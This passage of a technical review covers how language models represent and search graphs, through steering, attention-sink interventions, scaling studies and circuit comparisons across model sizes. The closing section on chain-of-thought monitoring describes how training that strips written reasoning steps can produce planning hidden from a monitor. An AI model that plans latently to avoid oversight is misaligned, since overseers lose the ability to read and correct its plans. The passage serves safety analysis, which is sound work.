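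In the steering experiment, the researchers averaged final-position activations over 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts, then added the difference between the two averages to new ring prompts. At five times its original length, this vector recovered 0.449 of the contrast between grid and ring. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and one computed with shuffled graph labels recovered −0.006. Subtracting the grid-ring vector moved the predictions the other way, to −0.192.

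These controls show that the direction carries information about the type of graph and that the model's predictions depend on it. They don't show that the direction encodes the graph's layout. A grid walk visits the four central words twice as often as the corners, whereas a ring walk visits all words equally. If the words kept their places across prompts, the vector could have worked partly by favouring words that are common in grid walks. The vector also had much less effect on held-out edges, which are the best test of whether the model has inferred more than it has seen.

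Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses copying and inferred structure together. That is possible, but their experiments give much better evidence that graph information affects the prediction than that the model inferred it from the whole graph.

### An energy that rises

One measurement by Kowalyshyn and colleagues suggests that the vectors matched the ring less well as the context grew. They divide the Dirichlet energy by the overall variation in the vectors, so that shrinking the vectors doesn't lower it. Lower values should still mean a better match with the graph. This normalized energy rose from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, although the plot showed the ring more clearly. They nevertheless present the rise as consistent with the improvement in the model's predictions.

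The rise of 0.043 is smaller than the reported spread of 0.076, so it may be noise. Either way, it isn't evidence that the vectors came to match the graph better. By the same formula, random vectors on a 16-word ring would score about 1.07, and one round of Arditi's mixing would reduce that to about 0.40. The measured vectors are therefore somewhat aligned with the ring, but most of their variation is unrelated to it. A plot of two components can still look orderly because it leaves out the other dimensions.

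All the interventions in this dispute used Llama-3.1-8B. Park and colleagues saw similar maps in other models, but nobody tested whether removing the same heads or dimensions has the same effect there. Barez and colleagues note that induction involves more components in larger models than in the two-layer models where researchers first described it. The balance between copying and any use of a map could differ with model size.

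### Attention that matches an edge list

A random walk lists connected nodes one after another, but an edge list only keeps the two ends of each edge together, so the model has to connect edges that may be far apart in the text. In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found heads in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen3 models whose attention follows the structure of such lists. To make the pattern visible, the researchers grouped the edges by source node, as in `(0,1) (0,3) (2,3)`. These heads then attend mainly within each group, producing a sawtooth shape in the attention map.

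The researchers describe this as reconstructing the graph's topology, but their target matrix links only tokens from edges that share a source. In the two-branch graph, it would link S-A1 with S-B1 but not with A1-A2, which is the connection a search has to make.

Much of these heads' attention goes to the first token of the prompt instead, whatever that token is. This attention sink leaves less for the edges. If the sink takes a share λ, the output at position i is approximately

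$$h_i = \lambda v_0 + (1-\lambda)\,h_i^{\text{graph}},$$

where $v_0$ is the first token's value vector and $h_i^{\text{graph}}$ is what attention to related edges alone would give. Differences between nodes shrink by the factor 1 − λ.

Their method, SLASH, multiplies the sink's weight by a factor γ below 1 and shares the freed attention among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. With λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the sink's share falls to 0.4 and every other weight triples. The model needs no further training, though Liu and colleagues choose γ separately for each model and task on a small set of examples. Accuracy changed as follows:

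| Model | Connectivity | Cycle detection | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.340 → 0.340 | 0.180 → 0.573 | 0.030 → 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 → 0.797 | 0.660 → 0.680 | 0.018 → 0.015 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.420 → 0.388 | 0.645 → 0.690 | 0.018 → 0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.537 → 0.858 | 0.395 → 0.905 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.217 → 0.733 | 0.545 → 0.740 | 0.025 → 0.037 |

Some of the gains are very large, but they may not all come from better reasoning about graphs. Connectivity is a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Qwen3-14B's original score of 0.217 suggests that many of its answers were unusable or biased towards one option. On a yes-or-no question about molecules that inhibit HIV, Qwen3-8B went from 0.003 to 0.670, which is hard to explain unless it had rarely given a clear yes or no before. Accuracy on shortest paths, where the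 model can't succeed by guessing yes or no, hardly changed.

The gains also don't show that the sawtooth heads are responsible, because the results in the table come from changing every head in the layers that contain them. When Liu and colleagues changed only the selected heads, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on cycles fell from 0.395 to 0.143, whereas changing whole layers raised it to 0.905. They suggest that changing single heads disrupts coordination between heads. The experiment shows that reducing attention to the first token can help, but not that the model uses the adjacency-like pattern.

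Even without the intervention, grouping edges by source raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on cycles from 0.565 to 0.663. SLASH still worked on ungrouped lists, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.315 to 0.843, so its benefit doesn't depend on the grouping that makes the sawtooth visible.

### Related edges that are far apart

*Lost-in-Distance* (Firooz, Sanjabi et al., 2024) measured how textual distance affects Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4. One task was to count the common neighbours of two nodes in a random 1,000-node graph. The prompt listed each node's connections, about 100 on average, and the two nodes shared about ten of them. A common neighbour is the middle node of a two-edge path, so the model has to match entries across the two lists.

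The researchers placed the shared neighbours at the beginning, middle or end of each list, which changed the distance between matching entries but not the graph. To separate this from the known tendency of models to overlook information in the middle of a prompt, they model accuracy as

$$F(p_1,p_2) = c\,G(p_1)\,G(p_2)\,H(|p_2-p_1|).$$

Here G is the accuracy when the model only has to find an edge at a given position, H is the effect of distance, and c is a constant. Accuracy fell by up to a factor of six as the distance grew. Firooz and colleagues observed the drop in all three models and with three ways of writing the edges, so increasing the Llama model's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters didn't remove it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

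This experiment shows that text order causes errors, but it doesn't look inside the models. Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, attribute such errors to rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. If the similarity between query and key is spread evenly over all rotation speeds, the fraction of the expected attention score that remains at a gap of δ tokens is about

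$$r(\delta) \approx 1 - \frac{\ln\delta + 0.577}{\ln b},$$

where b is the base that sets the rotation speeds. With b = 10,000, about 69 percent remains at a gap of 10 tokens, 44 percent at 100 and 19 percent at 1,000.

Reordering the nodes can't always avoid long gaps. If a node has 100 neighbours, at least one neighbour must be 50 or more places away from it in any ordering. In the two-branch graph, however, listing the nodes from A4 through S to B4 puts all neighbours next to each other. A shuffled edge list can still separate the edges that the search has to join.

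The formula describes an average case, and trained heads can do better. An induction head has to find matching words hundreds of tokens back in a random walk, so rotary encoding doesn't prevent precise attention over long distances. Still, Loveland and colleagues find that errors on a controlled task go along with weaker attention between neighbours. They also argue that better node orders, larger models and fine-tuning tend to help by counteracting this loss.

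The GaLA intervention raises the attention scores between graph neighbours in selected heads without changing the model's weights. It improved node classification by up to 18.6 percent on partly synthetic data and 5.0 percent on real data. This is causal evidence that missing attention between neighbours limits performance. But GaLA takes the links from the graph itself, so the model no longer has to work out which nodes are neighbours. Classifying a node from its neighbours' text also doesn't require finding a path through the graph.

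### From one neighbour to two steps

The interventions on random walks show what causes one kind of prediction, the choice of a neighbour of the current word. On a star graph, this corresponds to the easy steps after the first node. At S, an induction head would copy both A1 and B1, since both have followed S, and could not tell which leads to A4. A model that uses a map to find neighbours might still not use it to plan a route.

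*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use the map for anything beyond continuing the walk. The study covered Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2 with 13 billion. All of them could form such maps and reliably predicted valid neighbours when the walk continued. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to name the next word in its reply, accuracy dropped sharply, even though the maps were equally good in both cases.

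An induction circuit would fail in this way because, in the reply, the token just before the answer is no longer the last word of the walk. Looking up what followed that token therefore doesn't give a neighbour. The result supports copying as the main mechanism for continuing a walk, although Lepori and colleagues didn't intervene on the heads.

In a second task, the model had to infer a rule such as "move two cells down" from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new word. The two words in each example were never consecutive in the walk, so copying a neighbour didn't help. Accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid was about 40 percent, but the six examples and the question used 13 of the 16 words, so guessing among the other three would be right a third of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75 percent. They could apply the rule when given the layout,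 but they made little use of the map in their own activations, even for a fixed move of two steps.

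## Scaling comparisons: larger models against harder graphs

Five studies vary the number of steps, the size of the graph or the size of the model, and record when models stop learning graph tasks.

Two of the studies list the graph in the prompt. Saparov and colleagues trained small models on larger and larger graphs. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis gave star graphs to models ranging from one with 1.6 million parameters to GPT-5.4.

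In the other three papers, the models store the graph in their weights. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov trained models to tell whether one node leads to another. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) had models fill in missing edges of a knowledge graph, whose nodes are things such as people or places and whose edges carry labels such as "is the capital of". In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?"

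| Study | Graph | What changed | What stayed fixed | Mechanism inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saparov and colleagues, growing graphs | Prompt | Number of nodes, and with it the maximum lookahead | 8 layers, hidden size 16 | No |
| Saparov and colleagues, growing models | Prompt | Model width | 31 nodes | No |
| Saparov and colleagues, depth-first search | Prompt, with visited nodes | Graph size, then model size | 3 layers, then 35 nodes | No |
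| Saparov and colleagues, selection-inference | Prompt, with visited edges | Graph size, then model size | 4 layers, then 45 nodes | No |
| Roy and Saparov | Weights | Embedding width (32 to 1,024), graph size and shape | 4 layers | No |
| Wang, Tan and colleagues | Weights | Width and layers, properties of the graph | Batch size, usually 10,000 training steps | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Weights | Number of relations in a question, amount of data, model size | The stored facts within each dataset | Only in GPT-2 small (12 layers) |
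| *The Depth Ceiling* | Prompt | Branch length, number of branches, model | Star shape, one branch length per training run | Attention, only in the smallest model |

None of the five studies examines the mechanism at more than one model size. Dai and colleagues did, but only at widths of 96 and 192.

### Larger graphs in the prompt

In their first series, Saparov and colleagues kept the model at eight layers and raised the maximum number of nodes. For each graph size, they trained 14 models that differed only in their random seeds. Each model was trained on 236 million graphs from the balanced distribution, in which long searches are as common as short ones. They counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5 percent accuracy on the training data. As the graphs grew, the share of successful runs fell almost to zero, and even among successful runs, the lowest test loss rose faster and faster.

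A shortage of layers can't explain this. If each layer doubled the range of path merging, eight layers would cover 256 steps, far more than a graph of a few dozen nodes requires. The models used on larger graphs were also wider, because each label and position has its own slot in the input vector.

The series changes several kinds of difficulty at once. Larger graphs have longer prompts and can require longer searches. In balanced graphs, the largest possible lookahead is half the number of nodes other than the start, so it is 15 for 31 nodes and 20 for 41.

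For the second series, Saparov and colleagues fixed the maximum at 31 nodes and varied the width of the model. Larger models reached a plateau sooner, at a loss of about 1, but the time they then took to find the full solution showed no clear relation to their size. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the correct node a probability of about 37 percent, roughly what a model would get by guessing among two or three neighbours of the start. The models may be guessing this way on the plateau, but Saparov and colleagues don't identify what they do there.

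They conclude that more parameters alone won't produce robust search, but allow that much larger models might still learn it. The experiment used four seeds per model size, and results varied a lot between seeds, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of size. GPT-style models with a causal mask and rotary position encoding, tested with two seeds per setting, behaved the same way.

### Searching in writing

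Writing out the search step by step should remove the need for lookahead. Saparov and colleagues tested this with two tasks. In the depth-first task, the input contains the edges and the nodes visited so far, and the model predicts the next node to visit. If the search in the two-branch graph has gone from S down to B4, the model has to find the remaining unvisited child of S and output A1.

Three-layer models learned this task at every graph size tested, which agrees with Ma and Sojoudi's proof that a fixed number of layers is enough for depth-first search. But the task became harder for them to learn as the graphs grew. When the maximum graph size was fixed at 35 nodes, larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation.

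The second task, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The model first selects a visited node that has an unvisited child, then outputs one of that node's unvisited children. Four-layer models again did worse as the graphs grew, and at 45 nodes, increasing the model's size didn't help.

Surprisingly, the models were good at selecting a node and poor at naming its child. To name the child, a model only has to find an edge that begins with the selected node and check that its other end is unvisited. Neither task requires lookahead, so something else must cause part of the difficulty with large graphs, perhaps having to pick one edge out of a long list. The same problem probably contributes to the failures in the original search task.

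### Larger graphs in the weights

A larger graph can be easier for a model that stores the graph in its weights. Roy and Saparov gave four-layer models two nodes from a fixed directed graph and trained them to answer whether a path leads from the first to the second. They ran every experiment with ten seeds and tested on pairs held out from training.

Wider embeddings lowered the test loss on a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, where edges run in one direction along each axis, and accuracy approached 100 percent. On ten separate chains of ten nodes, they raised the test loss and did not improve accuracy.

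Roy and Saparov explain the difference by embeddability. They call a graph a k-dimensional grid if one can give every node u a vector $\Psi(u)$ of k numbers such that

$$u \text{ leads to } v \iff \Psi(v)_i \ge \Psi(u)_i \text{ for every } i.$$

On the 100-node grid, the two numbers are a node's row and column. A model that has learned them can answer any query with one comparison, without following edges. The paper argues that separate chains are harder to embed and gives an example of two chains that can't share a single line.

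Two coordinates are enough for any number of chains, however. Removing S from the two-branch graph leaves two chains, which one can place at

$$\Psi(A_i) = (i,\ 10+i), \qquad \Psi(B_i) = (10+i,\ i).$$

Both coordinates rise along each chain. Going from any A to any B raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, so the comparison correctly gives no path. Ten chains work the same way with larger offsets. The chains are therefore as embeddable as the grid by Roy and Saparov's definition, so the difference must come from how easily the model learns the coordinates during training.

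The amount of useful data may be the reason. The 100-node grid contains 2,925 ordered pairs where the first node leads to the second, while ten chains of ten contain 450. The results for different graph sizes are consistent with this explanation. With ten chains, accuracy rose from about 60 percent on 50 nodes to 80 percent on 100 and close to 100 percent on 200 or more. Longer chains give each node more partners to learn from. The test also put the smallest graph at a disadvantage. Its ten chains of five nodes have only 60 connected pairs more than one step apart, and the researchers removed at least 20 of those from the training data.

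The results for higher-dimensional grids fit this explanation too. Models had much more trouble with a five-dimensional grid of 100 nodes than with a one-dimensional one. Raising the embedding width from 256 to 1,024 hardly helped, but raising the number of nodes to 400 did help. Roy and Saparov didn't look at the vectors their models learned, so the claim that the successful models use coordinates is still a hypothesis.

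### The smallest model that is large enough

Wang, Tan and colleagues looked for the point at which extra parameters stop helping. They generated knowledge graphs from rules, such as that a father's father is a grandfather, and held out some of the edges the rules imply. They then trained Llama-style models of many sizes on the remaining edges. In the test, the model was given a node and a relation and had to choose the right node from ten options.

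After long training, test loss first fell as models got larger and then rose, because the largest models overfitted. Earlier checkpoints of the larger models could match the best result but didn't beat it.

The smallest model to reach the best loss grew roughly in proportion to a quantity called graph search entropy,

$$H(G) = N_e\,(\log\lambda + H^r(G)),$$

where $N_e$ is the number of nodes and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. The term log λ measures how unpredictable the next node of a random walk can be, and $H^r(G)$ measures how unpredictable the next relation is. Suppose each of 10,000 nodes has four outgoing edges with four different relations, and four incoming ones. Each term is then 2 bits, so the entropy is 40,000 bits. The fitted line adds about 124 parameters per bit, which comes to about 5 million parameters for this graph.

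The line explains much of the variation between synthetic graphs ($R^2 = 0.85$). Its prediction was also close to the best model size for FB15K-237, a real knowledge graph with 14,505 nodes. Inverting the slope gives 0.008 bits per parameter, far below the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for plain memorization, though the two studies define bits differently.

Graph search entropy measures how many ways a walk can continue at each node and doesn't depend on how many steps a rule requires. Wang, Tan and colleagues varied the numbers of nodes, edges, relations and rules, but report no experiment on rule length. Their law therefore predicts how large a model has to be for a bigger or more varied graph, but not for deeper search.

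### More steps along a given path

Yao and colleagues did vary the number of steps. Their larger dataset has 500 people in five groups of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher", that lead to people in the next group. The model is trained on these facts and on questions that combine two, three or four relations, each counting as one hop. Each question specifies every relation, so the model never has to choose between branches and only has to follow several memorized edges in a single forward pass.

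GPT-2 small, trained from scratch, learned the two-, three- and four-hop tasks, but the amount of data it needed grew quickly with the number of hops. For two hops, 20,000 questions were enough. Of the amounts tested, the smallest that worked was 200,000 for three hops and 2 million for four. Yao and colleagues call this growth exponential, which is plausible but based on only three data points.

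The main cause is the number of possible combinations of relations. With only one relation allowed in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. This restriction leaves 40,000 possible questions, the same number as in the two-hop task.

Larger models needed about the same amount of data. On a smaller dataset with 250 people and ten relations, accuracy in percent was:

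| Model | 3 hops, 8,000 questions | 3 hops, 20,000 questions | 4 hops, 40,000 questions | 4 hops, 80,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6 | 99.9 | 9.2 | 96.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 13.9 | 99.9 | 10.2 | 99.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 22.0 | 100 | 11.0 | 99.6 |

The medium and large models ran only once, but all three sizes fail and succeed at the same amounts of data. The amounts tested are far apart, so a reduction of less than half in the data needed might not show up.

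The number of layers matters when a model has very few. Among models with two to five layers, reaching 90 percent took three layers for two hops, four layers for three hops and five layers for four hops. GPT-2 small already has twelve layers, so the larger versions of GPT-2 add layers that these questions don't require.

Probes and activation patching in GPT-2 small show why each hop takes about one layer. The final position represents each person along the path in turn. Changing the first person had the most effect in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later people in later layers. This process adds one edge at a time, as does the backward chaining in Brinkmann and colleagues' model.

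To double its range instead, the model would have to work out "the teacher of the instructor" for all 100 possible people before looking up Jennifer. Yao and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind exists if the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question. For some sets of relations, the number of layers L must then satisfy

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

for k hops, p-bit numbers, width d and H heads. But for GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem places no real restriction on questions with four hops. A table of 100 names would fit into one of the model's vectors. The slow method is more likely a result of training than of what the architecture can represent.

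### One branch length at a time

*The Depth Ceiling* distinguishes what a model can do from what training finds. Each model trains on star graphs of a single branch length, so it can't learn a method on short branches and then extend it to longer ones. It outputs only the first node after the start, so it gets no credit for a search that is one step short.

Because random guessing succeeds more often with fewer branches, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy on graphs with k branches into a skill score,

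$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. They say that a model has latent planning capacity at branch length m if its skill is above a threshold for at least one of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches. A model that guesses would pass the threshold for a given number of branches at most once in 100,000 tests.

By this measure, training from scratch and fine-tuning gave the following results:

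| Model | Training graphs | Longest branch learned | Numbers of branches solved at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | All five |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | All five |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The small transformer has eight layers and one attention head. It failed at length 4, which agrees with Frydenlund's finding that unmodified GPT-style models fail on nine-node graphs. Versions with 16 or 32 layers, up to eight heads or up to four times the width also failed at length 4.

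Compared with the small transformer, pretrained models improved more on the number of branches than on their length. The small transformer couldn't handle ten branches even at length 3, where it failed to learn that the answer must be a neighbour of the start. Qwen2.5-7B solved that task perfectly but failed at length 4. The number of nodes doesn't explain the larger models' failures, since GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of length 3 (31 nodes) but failed on two branches of length 6 (13 nodes).

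Models typically learned in two stages. They first learned to name any neighbour of the start, and then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. At length 5, success looks partly accidental. Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four and five branches but not the simpler ones with two or three, and GPT-4o failed only with four. As in Saparov and colleagues' experiments, the outcome may depend on the random seed, so a single failed run is weak evidence of a limit.

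The models also differ in more than size. GPT-4o had 100 training graphs and the small transformer had 100,000. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the limit for closed models, but consider it unlikely because performance drops abruptly from one length to the next. GPT-4o also had some skill to begin with, averaging 0.68 at length 3 without fine-tuning or examples. Its pretraining may well have included problems of many depths, so fixing the branch length during fine-tuning doesn't fully prevent it from building on easier cases.

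### How firm is the limit of seven for GPT-5.4?

OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it with prompts alone and turned its hidden reasoning off. With three solved examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.82 at length 5 and 0.63 at length 6. It was detectably above chance at length 7 but not at length 8. They treat length 7 as a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve, because fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting with examples in every other model.

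Without examples, GPT-5.4's limit was five, with an average skill of 0.19 at length 6. That limit depends heavily on the threshold. With ten branches, a model needs at least 26 correct answers out of 100 to count as planning, and the reported skill of 0.17 at length 6 corresponds to 25 correct answers. One more would have raised the limit to six. GPT-5.4's performance declines gradually, unlike that of the fine-tuned models, so a single number describes it less well.

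The newest model in any of these experiments is the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, so the results don't show how later models would perform.

### Beyond the training length

Models that had learned one branch length could often handle longer ones. Xu and colleagues took each model's checkpoint trained on the hardest graphs it had solved and tested it on branch lengths 3 to 10. Qwen3-32B, trained on length 5, stayed above chance up to length 8. The paper also gives 8 as the overall maximum, although one passage implies 9 for GPT-4o. Yet models trained directly on length 6 never got above chance. The models evidently had the capacity for longer searches, but training only on long branches failed to develop it.

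On longer branches, 95 percent of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned only length 3, named a node on the correct branch other than the first. These errors are consistent with always going back two edges from the goal. In the two-branch graph, a model doing this would start at A4 and answer A2. A model that compared only the neighbours of S, for example by their distance to the goal, would answer A1 or B1.

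This is indirect evidence for backward chaining in one model. These errors made up a smaller share in more capable models, and Xu and colleagues suggest that those models learn several strategies at once. The researchers didn't examine activations or attention in any of the language models.

They did examine attention in the small transformer. Their backtracking ratio is the share of the final position's attention to edge tokens, summed over layers, that goes to edges on the correct path. If the A branch gets three times as much of this attention as the B branch and the goal is A4, the ratio is 0.75. Attention spread evenly over k branches gives 1/k.

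At length 4, where the model failed, the ratio was within 0.01 of 1/k for every number of branches. At length 3, it was well above 1/k for three, four and five branches. In the attention maps for four and five branches, early layers also attend to the goal and later ones to edges nearer the start, as expected of backward chaining.

With two branches, the model solved length 3 perfectly with a ratio of about one half. Xu and colleagues suggest that it follows one branch and, if the goal isn't there, picks the other. A low ratio therefore doesn't rule out successful search, nor does a high ratio prove backward chaining, since a model that identifies the correct branch by any method might attend to it afterwards. Patching, which Brinkmann and colleagues used, would test this more directly.

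### From written steps back to latent ones

The limit almost disappears when models write out the path before answering. Xu and colleagues trained models to trace it back from the goal, which for the two-branch graph means writing A4, A3, A2 and A1. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect at length 20, the longest tested, even with ten branches and 201 nodes. The small transformer solved most settings, including length 20 with up to five branches.

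This seems to conflict with Saparov and colleagues' finding that their models struggled with written search on 45-node graphs, but their task was harder. Their models searched forwards through graphs with many choices, whereas each written step back from the goal of a star graph is a single lookup. Their models were also small and had no pretraining.

Xu and colleagues then removed the written steps from the training targets one at a time, starting with the goal, until only the answer remained. After this training, the small transformer could find the first node in one forward pass on branches of up to length 6, twice as long as it had managed when trained on answers alone. This worked only with two branches, and with three or more the model still failed at length 4. The two-branch result is still good evidence that the model's eight layers can carry out a longer search than it learns through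 ordinary training.

### Why mixed lookaheads lead to deeper search

The six-layer model that Saparov and colleagues trained on balanced graphs handled lookaheads of up to 20, while GPT-4o learned no branch longer than 5. Xu and colleagues, like Frydenlund, credit the mixture of search depths in the balanced training data, which lets a model extend short searches to longer ones.

The balanced model's circuit illustrates this. Saparov and colleagues found that, on graphs with a lookahead of 9, nodes on the path mostly copied from the node one step before them in layers 1 and 2, two steps before in layer 3, and four steps before in layer 4. The first layers alone are enough for short searches, so training on short searches can develop those layers, and the later ones can build on their output.

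Frydenlund's experiments come closest to a controlled test. Mixing shorter and longer branches was one of the changes that let eight-layer GPT-style models learn star graphs, so the mixture is a likely cause, though only for small graphs.

Yao and colleagues' results complicate the explanation. They added two-hop and three-hop questions to the four-hop training data. When they mixed all the questions from the start, the model still needed 2 million four-hop questions, but 100,000 were enough, along with 132,000 easier ones, when they introduced the questions in order of difficulty. The balanced graphs weren't introduced in any such order, and it's unclear why mixing was enough there. The model may have learned the short searches first by itself.

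Other differences could contribute. The balanced model had no causal mask and was trained on 883 million different graphs, whereas the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* was trained on the same 100,000 graphs up to 500 times. To measure the effect of the mixture, one could train that transformer on branches of lengths 2 to 8 and leave everything else unchanged.

Mixed training doesn't remove the limits. The growing-graph experiments used balanced data throughout, and the share of successful runs still fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. In both studies, search also extended only a little beyond the training range. The balanced model trained on up to 12 steps and reached 14, while Qwen3-32B trained on up to 5 and reached 8.

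### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Xu and colleagues apply their results to chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method in which an overseer reads a model's written reasoning to catch harmful or deceptive plans before the model acts. The method works only if the model needs to write its reasoning down. If models can't discover deep plans within a forward pass, they have to write out complex ones, and the overseer can read them.

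In most of the paper, the researchers say only that the case for monitoring is stronger if similar limits hold outside path finding. In an appendix, they go further and say that the work confirms written reasoning to be "a fundamental necessity". The experiments don't support that, because they cover one graph shape and training on a single depth, while ordinary training data contains problems of many depths. The researchers also acknowledge that real tasks may offer cues that make a long search unnecessary. A harmful plan that takes three steps would already be within reach of every model in the study.

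In the experiment with removed steps, the small transformer learned to plan six steps ahead on two-branch graphs because its training gradually deleted the text that a monitor would have read. A developer who trained a language model to shorten its reasoning, perhaps only to save computation, might also unintentionally teach it to plan without writing out steps that a monitor could read.

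## Whether the same circuit recurs in models of different sizes

Researchers have compared circuits across model sizes for tasks such as choosing the right name in a sentence or deciding which of two numbers is larger, but hardly ever for graph problems, so these comparisons are only indirect evidence about graph search. Some test whether models of different sizes use the same algorithm, others whether they have the same kinds of components at a similar relative depth, and still others whether the same method of analysis works on all of them.

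### Three claims that can come apart

Suppose a 6-layer and a 24-layer model both solve the two-branch graph. In each row of this table, only one of the claims is true:

| True claim | 6-layer model | 24-layer model | Why the other claims fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm | One head per layer steps back from A4 to A1, in layers 2 to 4 | Dozens of heads share the same steps, in layers 20 to 22 | The steps come much later, and patching single heads shows nothing because other heads compensate |
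| Same components | Heads in the middle layers match node labels, and the final position uses them to step back from A4 | Heads in the middle layers match node labels, and every position uses them to join sets of reachable nodes | The algorithms differ, and an analysis of the final position misses most of the larger model's search |
| Same method | Patching finds heads in layers 2 to 4 that step back from A4 | Patching finds heads in layers 20 to 22 that compare distances between nodes | Both the algorithm and the depth differ |

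The unified framework that Dai and colleagues claim covers operations that several tasks share, so it doesn't settle any of these questions about model size.

### One algorithm for choosing a name

The best evidence for a recurring algorithm comes from indirect object identification, in which a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied this task in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order.

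Researchers found three steps in the 160-million-parameter model. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Other heads pass this information to the final position and steer attention away from John. Name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy that name, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name.

To check whether larger models take the same steps, they used path patching to compute

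$$\text{score} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{step}}}{\Delta_{\text{all}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{step}}$ is the change in the logit difference between the two names after disabling the heads assigned to a step. $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ is the change after disabling every head that could feed the same target. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50 percent, and those for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads were above 70 percent.

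Unlike the 160-million-parameter model, the larger models also used heads that detect duplicate tokens. If a score is just above 50 percent, other heads could still contribute a good deal. The scores also measure only known steps, so they might miss an additional method that appears only in larger models.

Individual heads were much less stable than the algorithm. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, but the algorithm's three steps remained in place. The same algorithm can therefore run on different heads even within one model.

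Tigges and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They measured this only between checkpoints of the same model, since heads in models of different sizes have no natural one-to-one match. Across model sizes, they compared the number of components in the circuit, which grew with model size (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 over four tasks). A larger circuit may still run the same algorithm, with each step spread over more heads.

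All four tasks were simple enough for small models to solve. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Graph search allows at least two, backward chaining and path merging.

### Grammar in Pythia and Gemma models

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, extended the size range to 12 billion parameters. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is a complete sentence, but if "that" replaces "who", the verb "liked" still needs an object, such as "her". The model therefore has to carry information from "who" to the verb.

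They patched activations between such pairs of prompts in Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and in Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion. For these sentences, the score of a component is equivalent to the average of

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b\mid b)}{p(y_s\mid b)}\cdot\frac{p^*(y_s\mid b,s)}{p^*(y_b\mid b,s)}\right).$$

Here b and s are the two prompts, $y_b$ and $y_s$ are their correct continuations, and $p^*$ is the probability after an activation from s replaces the one in b. If the model initially gives a full stop four times the probability of "her", and patching makes "her" four times as probable as the full stop, the score is log 16, or about 2.8.

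At every size, the mechanism was localized and shared by several constructions, including questions and relative clauses. In Pythia 1B, three heads in layers 7 and 9 stood out, and amplifying their outputs improved the model's results on most of the relevant grammar tests that still had room for improvement. For words such as "any", which need a suitable context such as a negation, the same method found that the important components varied between constructions.

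Models with more layers did this processing at an earlier relative depth. But the Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which have the same number of layers, had similar score distributions. Because these two models also had the same training data, comparing them comes close to a controlled test of width. However, Kumon and Yanaka judged the similarity from plots, without a numerical measure, and they amplified heads only in models with 1 billion parameters.

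### Comparing numbers in three model families

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, an ACL student research workshop paper, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits carry over between model families as well as sizes. They asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and patched activations between prompts with the two numbers swapped. An effect of 1 means patching one head restores the full logit difference between "Yes" and "No". In the table, relative depth runs from 0 percent for the first layer to 100 percent for the last.

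| Model | Layers | Relative depth of strongest head | Effect of strongest head | Effect of second-strongest head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
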